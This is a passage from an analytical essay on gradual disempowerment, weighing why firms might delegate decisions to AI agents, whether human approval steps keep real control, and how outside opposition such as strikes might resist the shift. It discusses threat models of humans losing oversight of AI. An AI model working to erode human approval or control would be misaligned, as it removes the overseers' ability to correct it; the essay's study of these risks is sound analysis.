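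Critch compares competitive pressure to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one friend stops, the others keep going and the one who stopped hurries to catch up, so changing the whole group's plan can be easier than keeping one person away. By the same reasoning, a rule for a whole industry might succeed where appeals to individual firms had failed.

Obedient AI might help owners reach such agreements. Han and colleagues suggest that delegating to an agent can act as a commitment, and two owners could use their agents to commit each other to keeping people in charge of important decisions.

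The owners would still have to verify the instructions. Davidson describes two countries whose AI systems are trying to make a deal. Each system would have to inspect the other's code and training data to trust its promise, but neither country will allow this because the inspecting system might pass on what it learned. Davidson also notes that the strongest commitments might require giving AI the military power to enforce them. Owners who did this would give up more of the human control they were trying to protect. A narrower agreement, such as one that lets human auditors inspect approval records, would avoid this problem but could cover only what the records show.

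### What human approval is worth

Most large companies in the surveys have not given agents general freedom to act. VentureBeat also found that the share of respondents expecting to keep human review of changes to live systems rose from July to August 2026. If owners felt a strong need to delegate before their rivals did, that share would probably have fallen.

But companies can keep the approval step and still lose real control, since managers often can't question what they approve. Kulveit compares this nominal authority to that of the British king, in whose name the government still collects taxes although he has little say over the money. A commenter on Davidson's post objected that English and French kings lost their power through rebellions and executions rather than quietly. The comparison shows that formal authority can outlast real power, but it is poor evidence that real power can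 be lost without anyone noticing.

Early adopters may also be right that the technology benefits them, for example if their reviewers were introducing more errors than they caught. Davidson goes further, arguing that people are so often selfish and mistaken that refusing to hand decisions to an AI that truly served their interests could be a serious error.

Owners can correctly judge what is best for their own firms and still contribute to a result that none of them wants, as the supplier did when it delegated to keep its orders. But if delegation is profitable whatever rivals do, people who want to preserve human influence would have to change the payoffs, for example by making firms liable for decisions that nobody reviewed.

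### Opposition from outside the firm

Even if no owner holds back, other people may resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse and leaving out the strikes, protests and political movements that have often accompanied disruptive technologies. Jedlička's examples include the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. The skilled professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may be better able to organize than the textile workers were.

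According to Jedlička, expecting an outcome can help cause it or help prevent it. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, but people who expect AI to take their jobs or influence may organize against it before it arrives. Owners who anticipate that opposition would have a reason to keep people in charge, even if they also feared their rivals.

Resistance of this kind depends on people noticing what they are losing. Most of Jedlička's examples concern jobs, and workers know when a machine has replaced them. A company that removes an approval step may not lay anyone off at first, and its customers may not be able to tell that the step is gone. Even the textile workers, who did resist, had little lasting effect on the use of machines.

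Jedlička also doubts that the change would be uniform, because countries differ in their laws, worker protections and control over companies. The European Union might require human approval while the United States left the choice to firms. Whether that difference lasted would depend on how much competition European firms faced from American ones. A hospital could keep human reviewers more easily than an exporter could, since few patients would go abroad for a faster decision.
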